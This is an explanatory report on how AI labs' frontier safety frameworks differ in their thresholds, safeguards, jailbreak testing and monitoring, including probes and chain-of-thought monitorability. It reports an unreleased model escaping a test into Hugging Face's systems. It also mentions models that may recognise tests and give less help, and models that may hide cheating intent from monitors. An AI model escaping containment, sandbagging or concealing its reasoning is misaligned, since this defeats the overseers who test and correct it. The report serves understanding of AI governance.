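# How AI labs disagree over adequate safety standards, and the part transparency and interpretability play

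## What is an AI lab's safety standard, and what is there to disagree about?

An AI lab's safety standard is the set of rules it uses to decide whether a model it has built is too dangerous to use or release, and what protection would make the model safe enough. Most large developers have put such rules into a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its frontier models (those among the most capable of their day) for severe risks and what it does about those risks. The risks are misuse, where a person uses a model to help cause harm, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Companies largely write their own frameworks, so one company might sell a model that another would hold back.

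### The if-then rule

Most frameworks have an if-then form. The company names in advance a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would require, then tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company applies the safeguards, or holds the model back if they are lacking. This approach has the advantage of committing the company before it has a finished product and customers waiting, but it requires the company to describe a danger nobody has yet seen.

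In an invented example, a developer is training a model called Heron. The developer's framework sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must provide stronger protections. Heron reaches the threshold if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Testers look for this ability during training and again before release. They use a copy of Heron without refusal training, because refusals can hide what a model can do, and they give it the search tools and repeated attempts that a determined user would have. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for this effort to bring out a model's full ability. The testers then give two groups of volunteers a ten-step task that serves as a harmless substitute for the dangerous laboratory work. Volunteers with only a search engine complete three steps on average,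 and volunteers with Heron complete six. The developer has to judge whether that difference amounts to significant help, and decides that it does.

The developer trains Heron to refuse requests of this kind and adds a classifier, a smaller model that screens conversations and blocks suspect ones. It also tightens security around Heron's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could train the model to stop refusing. A separate team attacks these defences and gets past the classifier in two days. Under the if-then rule, the developer can't release Heron until it has fixed the classifier and the team has tested the defences again. Some frameworks also include a higher threshold. If Heron could take a weapon project from design to synthesis without human help, the developer would need protections during training, before considering release, and might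 have to stop training without them.

### The parties

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want evolving, industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released many of its models with open weights, so anyone can run and alter them. Mistral, in Paris, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also built much of their following on open weights. It is hard for a developer to withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use after release.

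Outside the labs, METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, often before release. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades companies on their safety practices. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had agreed to give METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR has several roles in the dispute. It proposed the idea of frameworks, compares them, and assesses one of the companies that write them.

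### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

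OpenAI originally scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after safeguards. It could release only models scored medium or below, and continue developing only those scored high or below. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical, the level for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent", also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

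The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, let the company release a model if its abilities were well short of every threshold, or if they had passed one and the stronger safeguards were in place. But if Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", so even a plain if-then rule left some room between carrying on and stopping.

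By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks each for nine elements. All twelve frameworks contain some protection for released models, some form of accountability and some provision for revising the framework. The companies agree less on the if-then rule itself. Nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment (the release or use of a model), and eight contain conditions for halting development.

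Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA have conditions for halting development but not deployment. Only six companies combine thresholds with conditions for halting both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati developer G42. In its March 2025 edition, METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting deployment and seven with conditions for halting development. xAI and NVIDIA account for the slight increase in those totals later that year.

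A count like this shows whether an element is present, not how strict it is. For example, METR credits xAI with thresholds, although xAI describes them as thresholds it "may utilize". The twelve companies also focus on different risks. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, whereas Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer is among the twelve.

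Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which matches the company's practices to Californian and European requirements. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

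### Which versions are in force

These are the latest known versions as of early December 2026.

| Company | Document | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | In effect since 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | No number known | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | On the December 2025 list from METR |
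| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No number on the list | On the same list |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No number on the list | On the same list |

METR's list uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Anthropic went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in under three years. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, it said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may also have revised their documents since METR drew up its list.

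OpenAI's position is less settled. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had found that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. A different, unreleased model had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so version 2 probably still stands. But OpenAI's practice has moved beyond that version. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model may advance to each new stage, and the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated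 use.

The same two episodes show the if-then rule in use. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered stronger safeguards, as the rule provides. The rule gave no such protection in the Hugging Face case, because safeguards that depend on a developer's judgement of a model's abilities are not triggered when the developer misjudges them. According to Constantin's account, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

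### Where the parties split

Heron's developer had to settle four matters, and on each of them another company could reasonably have gone a different way.

Labs disagree about what should trigger protections. The developer compared volunteers who had Heron with volunteers who had a search engine. A rival might count only marginal risk, meaning the risk that Heron adds beyond a baseline such as what other companies' models already make possible. By that measure, the six steps might not trigger any protections. xAI and Magic rely on scores in standard tests. Microsoft prefers qualitative levels because it considers them more flexible while the science is still developing.

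People can also disagree about how much protection is enough. The classifier held for two days before it was breached. Some would call any breach a failure, while others would ask how many attackers have that team's skill and patience. The published wording does little to settle this. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and METR said in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

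Companies that agree on the threshold and the safeguards can still disagree about what evidence would show that a model is below the threshold or that the safeguards work. A trial with volunteers provides evidence about misuse, but almost none about what Heron would do if it worked unattended on the company's own servers. Tests of that kind of behaviour can be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

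Someone also has to decide what is safe enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Anthropic's current policy includes rules for outside review of its risk reports, including how reviewers are chosen. Californian law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but seems to let them choose where to set those thresholds. Both proposals of late 2026 would reach beyond individual companies, Amodei's through legislation and Altman and Brockman's through common industry standards.

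### Transparency, interpretability and the chain of thought

Much of the argument about evidence concerns what people can see of a company and of its models. Transparency is how much a company discloses to outsiders about its models, tests, incidents and decisions. For example, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues claim by claim that the expected harm from misalignment in its models is low, then lists weak points in the argument, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. Readers of the report learn how Anthropic reasons about its models, but they can't examine the models themselves.

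Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. Researchers can collect activations from cases where they know a model was attempting something, such as a break-in, and from cases where it was not, then train a small detector, called an activation probe, to tell the two apart. OpenAI uses such probes as the first layer of its monitoring, Business Today reported in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Interpretability lets researchers examine a model, but a company can do this without telling anyone outside.

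The chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts, and anyone with access to it can read it as ordinary prose. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat. A monitor, whether a person or another model, can catch this more easily than cheating by a model that leaves its intention out. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and actions. Reading the chain of thought differs from interpretability methods such as probes, which examine the computation behind the text, though people sometimes confuse the two because both are meant to show why a model acts as it does. A model could in principle write an innocent-looking chain of thought while a probe on its activations raised an alarm.

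A company can have any one of these without the others. It could study its models closely and publish none of the results. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro, but outsiders will learn of it because Goodfire is also due to publish its findings. A company could also disclose every test and incident without anyone, including its own staff, understanding why the model behaved as it did.

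## When does a model become dangerous enough to need special safeguards?

Companies set capability thresholds for when a model needs special safeguards, but they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, Google DeepMind on how much harm a model would add to the world, and xAI on scores in standard tests, as METR found when it compared the frameworks.

The choice of measure matters because abilities, harm and test scores don't always rise together. A model that can break into a well-defended network may add little harm if only fifty vetted researchers can use it, so it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can check test scores more easily than abilities or harm, but a score is evidence of danger only if the test resembles the dangerous task.

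### How the companies word their thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by three leading developers. The table below takes OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording from that paper, and Anthropic's from the company's newer *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
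|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
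| New biological or chemical weapons | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work now needs | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or does all the engineering or synthesis itself | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or automation leads to "double the rate of progress" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

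Meta's framework has nothing to set against the last row, and xAI doesn't commit itself to using its thresholds.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named sophisticated cyberattack as an ability that might need a threshold, but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 removed the reference in February 2026, and none of the four revisions since then has restored it, which explains the gap in Anthropic's column. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that Anthropic gave no reason. They suggest that the company may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would fit its definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the gap in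 this policy may not extend to all of its rules.

The gap had a practical effect in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as High and limited access to it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still have acted, since it had made clear that month that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, but unlike OpenAI it had not committed in advance to a response.

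The mismatch is wider for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical cyber level in September. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has no equivalent level. A developer using that framework would have to estimate how much severe harm Astra would add, which could depend on who had access to it. Astra would cross no cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy.

The companies describe their thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons in similar words but have classified their models differently. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as past its threshold in May 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High that August, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. In November, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may have been weaker at biology, or Google DeepMind may have wanted positive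 evidence where the other two acted despite uncertainty. An outsider can't tell which from the wording of the thresholds.

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares the model with the best AI models of 2023. The same model will tend to look more helpful against the 2021 baseline.

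Anthropic has had trouble applying its own threshold definitions. Its threshold for known weapons is called CB-1, and the one for new weapons is CB-2. In its April 2026 discussion of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. At the time, CB-2 referred to significant help for teams trying to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" gave such help if the definition was read literally. It argued that a literal reading missed the risk it had in mind, and judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2.

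In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold. A model now reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new wording requires more help from the model, but it also covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, while the old wording covered only far worse ones. Anthropic has since placed Claude Opus 5.5 past CB-1 but short of CB-2. The old wording does seem to have been poor, since "significant help" to an expert team could describe a good search engine. Still, a company invites suspicion when it rewrites a threshold after conceding that its models may have crossed it.

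Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research changed in a similar way. Until February 2026 it had two: a lower one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the lower threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept the higher one.

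Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. If a normal year's gains in computing power and algorithms amount to a ninefold increase in scale, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold increase. In July the company added that it would not count cases where AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant or reduced it. It wants to detect when AI progress starts to speed itself up, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

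### Putting a number on cyber harm

Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm, because this would put the companies' different wordings on one scale. Their model divides cyberattacks into ten pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and estimates the harm from each in an average year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

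They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the pathways, and multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. They acknowledge that the inputs are illustrative guesses. They fitted the pathways to an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which could be wrong by a factor of two in one direction or five in the other.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, the paper assumes that 50,000 attempts a year would happen without AI and that half would succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, and that 60 per cent of these would succeed, because the model completed the simulated attack six times out of ten. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

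Across all ten pathways, the model would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public service. The reference line is $1 billion, a figure taken from California's Senate Bill 53. The bill applies that figure to damage from a single incident, so the comparison with an annual total is only rough.

| How the developer releases the model | Factor | Added harm a year | Above $1 billion? |
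|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | Yes |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | Yes |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | Yes |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | No |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | No |

The factor for vetted users varies with the attacker. Common criminals would rarely pass the checks, but a state's agents could pose as a legitimate business. For groups that attack large companies, the authors set it at 0.009, meaning that vetting and monitoring would remove more than 99 per cent of the harm these groups could do with public access. If the true figure were 0.05, the safeguards would remove only 95 per cent. That would raise the total for vetted users from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion and reverse the verdict. The authors have no measurements for either figure, and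 call their factors targets for an audit.

Their conclusion about public access is firmer. Even if cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year without AI, the model would still add $13.6 billion. But about 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crime, and much less from the sophisticated break-ins that the companies' thresholds describe. By the same estimates, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to much weaker models as well, and it doesn't help in deciding where a threshold belongs between those models and Mythos Preview.

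The estimate could also be too high or too low. It may be too high because it leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders, which is probably greatest against common crime. Even if defenders stopped all the added harm from common crime, about $18 billion in added harm would remain. The estimate may be too low because it counts the model's help only in additional attacks. If existing ransomware gangs also began to succeed 60 per cent of the time, the added harm from ransomware would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion.

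The proposed threshold would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole simulated attack using a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). It doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model did this before 2026. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed this threshold in April. Higher thresholds would follow for finding software flaws without help and for breaking into well-defended targets.

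To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, they propose requiring the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so the test would not work as they intend. Requiring several successes in a fixed number of attempts would be more reliable.

### Why biology has no number yet

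The same formula gives no defensible threshold for biological weapons. Analysts can correct a bad guess about cyberattacks using breach reports or insurance claims. But almost no one has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times, so nobody has observed how often one would succeed, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can supply estimates, but there is no record to test them against.

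Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If a model doubled the chance of success at planning, the overall chance would also double, but it might still be very small if nearly every novice failed at the laboratory stages. Some stages, however, have more than one route. Two independent routes that each work one time in ten give a 19 per cent chance that at least one works, so a calculation that includes only one route understates the danger.

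Many tests measure knowledge, which matters most in the early stages. On a test of practical virology, leading models score about 52 per cent, against about 22 per cent for experts. Anthropic's trials come closer to the whole task, because they compare the plans people produce with and without a model. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of two that the company had chosen in advance as a signal. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the apparent fall may be noise. The model may also have detected the trial and given less help than it could.

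The paper concludes that no biological test is at once hard enough for current models, accepted by several companies and broad enough to cover the whole process. The future threshold it describes would rely on panels of experts to estimate how much a model helps at the stages that now stop most attackers, which are obtaining materials, preparing a weapon and delivering it. A simulation would combine those estimates and their uncertainty, and a large enough increase in the chance of success, perhaps a doubling, would trigger safeguards. Those stages may not stay difficult, because biological design tools and automated laboratories are already making some of the practical work easier. This is a reason to collect the estimates soon.

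### Measuring the speed of AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the speed of AI progress. A model would cross it if it made progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They don't try to model harm, because nothing like automated AI research has happened before.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's wording, and the paper shows that it can match Anthropic's. Three months at five times the normal speed yields 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double speed yields 24 months' worth. Both are 12 months' worth more than normal over the same period. The match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three and on using the same normal rate for both companies. The paper uses Anthropic's April text. The July version also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without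 significant help from AI, so the two thresholds may no longer match.

The measure of progress here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year, so progress sped up by a factor of 2.7, well short of five.

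But 2.7 is more than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. Mythos Preview doesn't cross that threshold on this evidence either, because the faster rate had lasted less than five months and Anthropic also asks whether automation plausibly caused it. Still, the result depends heavily on the period chosen, and a company could lower its measured rate by delaying a release. The measure would also detect any acceleration caused by Mythos Preview only in later models, because Anthropic made the gains in Mythos Preview before it had the model to help with research.

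### Judgement or numbers?

Anthropic has come to rely more on judgement. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance. It says that fixed tests may miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them ahead of time. It now says that a developer whose models reach a threshold should make "a strong argument" that they won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

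There are some good reasons not to tie a threshold to a specific test score. Leading models already score about 93 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so a threshold based on it would no longer distinguish between them. A developer that knows which test matters can also train its model to do well or badly on it. In biology, a precise number would make the risks seem better understood than they are.

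The company judging the argument also wants to sell the model. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's earlier rules also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Vague wording makes it easier to act on that incentive. A numerical threshold wouldn't remove the incentive, but it would let an outsider repeat the test and compare the result with the company's claim.

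Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals.

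The results on thresholds were among the weakest. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" that the companies had not made measurable. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers, which thresholds cannot cover until someone identifies them.

The scores assess companies' documents rather than their conduct, and give more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. All the authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that develops quantitative methods for AI risk, and one of them led the proposal that supplied the criteria. A company that prefers judgement to numbers was likely to score poorly. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for a policy that it replaced two months later.

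The case for numerical thresholds seems strongest in cybersecurity, where testers can run the same attack on every model, and weakest in biology. Companies could also combine thresholds with their own judgement. Anterola and colleagues intend their thresholds as a minimum, which would leave each company free to act earlier.

### What a test of the model can miss

All of these thresholds depend on what testers manage to get a model to do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and GovAI, argue in *Position* that testing before release will miss a growing share of what people can do with a model afterwards. They describe three sources of extra ability that don't require a better model.

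What a model can do depends partly on how much computing power it uses at run time. A user can let a model work for longer or make many attempts and combine the results. Using such a method, a small model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In a simulated network attack, giving models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt within a test's budget might therefore succeed for an attacker who can pay for more computing power.

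Users can also build a system around a model, with tools, detailed instructions or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a debugger and a tool for browsing code, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Building such a system costs far less than training a new model, and a good design can spread freely once people know it.

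Lastly, some users have resources that the developer's testers lack. A government might combine a model with classified data on software flaws or with its own weapons expertise. Few people have such resources, but combining them with a model could bring large gains.

A model could therefore cross a threshold months after release without any change to its weights. OpenAI's Critical cyber level partly allows for this by referring to a "tool-augmented model", but OpenAI still has to choose the tools and the budget for its tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. They suggest repeating the tests after release, as people find new ways to use the model. They also discuss rules for companies that build especially capable systems on someone else's model, and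 monitoring by the cloud providers that supply the computing power.

One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The paper accepts this and would keep thresholds on models, but it warns that cheaper ways to improve a model will let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level still requires the best models.

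Critics could also say that the alternatives are impractical. A great many companies build systems on top of models, and monitoring cloud customers raises legal, commercial and privacy problems. The authors concede most of this and argue only that preparation should start before thresholds on models have clearly failed. It is hard to say how soon that might happen. The authors give no overall estimate of how much ability current tests miss, and they think the part that comes from classified data or government expertise will be very hard to estimate.

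## Which safeguards against misuse are enough?

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to decide which safeguards would make it safe to release. No developer claims to have a safeguard that always works. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspected no provider could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round its safeguards. Companies therefore combine several imperfect layers, an approach called defence in depth. They disagree about how much misuse the layers may let through and how much harmless work they may block.

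### The layers

Developers start with refusal training. It costs little to run, but the model can respond only to the text it receives. A security engineer and a criminal may make the same request in the same words, and a user can keep rewording a request.

Classifiers check the request, the answer or both during the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set them for Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026. They block clearly harmful requests, such as for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as for a search for security flaws. They also block some requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, so the user usually still gets an answer, but a poorer one.

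Account monitoring looks for patterns across conversations, so it may catch someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. Monitoring requires stored conversations, and Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to accept 30 days of data retention, a drawback for firms with confidential work. Anthropic has since designed a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. This solves much of the privacy problem, but the check is weaker when the reviewers are colleagues of the person misusing the model.

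Identity checks help a company establish who is making a request, which it can't determine from the text alone. The company can then offer tiered access, giving vetted users abilities that it withholds from everyone else. Applying takes time and paperwork, and some applicants never qualify. A criminal who steals a vetted account, or works for a vetted firm, gets the same abilities.

All of these layers fail if someone steals the weights, so companies also protect those, though ordinary users hardly notice. The Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks in force in 2025 and found that Anthropic's security standard defined which attackers it was and wasn't meant to stop. Google DeepMind referred to security levels from the research organisation RAND but didn't specify the measures, because it expected them to change a great deal.

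### How well the layers work

A safeguard can fail by missing a harmful request or by blocking a harmless one, and a developer can always reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported both error rates in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). On 10,000 test prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, their classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7 per cent. In a public trial soon afterwards, one participant still found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole class of harmful requests.

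The figures that companies published in 2026 are harder to interpret. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI tested it on a set of cyber jailbreaks. It refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts aren't independent, and other layers of safeguards would stop some of them. Still, the calculation shows why developers need to detect failed attempts before one succeeds.

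Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better than older ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, and in early tests both were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting the models' refusal limits. It also tightened the default restrictions on risky cyber requests, acknowledging that this would block some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

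For Fable 5, Anthropic reported hours of testing, whereas OpenAI had reported a rate. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, and the safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. It is difficult to know from this whether a well-funded team with a year to spare would find one.

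Attackers are probably rare, so even safeguards that activate in only 5 per cent of sessions would mostly interrupt harmless ones. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker, the safeguards would interrupt about 500 of the 10,000, and at least 499 of those would be harmless. Anthropic conceded at launch that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms and lab results, because its tests suggested that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier that blocks these questions and cut the interruptions by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained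 blocked, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for the harmful requests missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy rather than greater leniency.

A similar problem affects Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1, released in September, has about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from its cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets the public use the model to find software flaws. The change may well be sensible, but it doesn't show that the classifiers have become more accurate.

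Users can at least see these interruptions. Fable 5 also launched with limits on requests to help develop competing AI models, and Anthropic chose not to show users when those limits made the model perform worse. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, in a passage that Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted with some unease. After complaints, Anthropic made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden safeguard is harder for an attacker to probe, but a legitimate user who doesn't know about it can't appeal and may rely on poor work.

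### Who gets the strongest cyber abilities

The labs have mostly dealt with their models' dangerous cyber skills by selling a restricted model to the public and a less restricted one to people they trust.

| Release in 2026 | What the public gets | What vetted users get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | No access | Access for selected partners |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fable 5, with strict classifiers | Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
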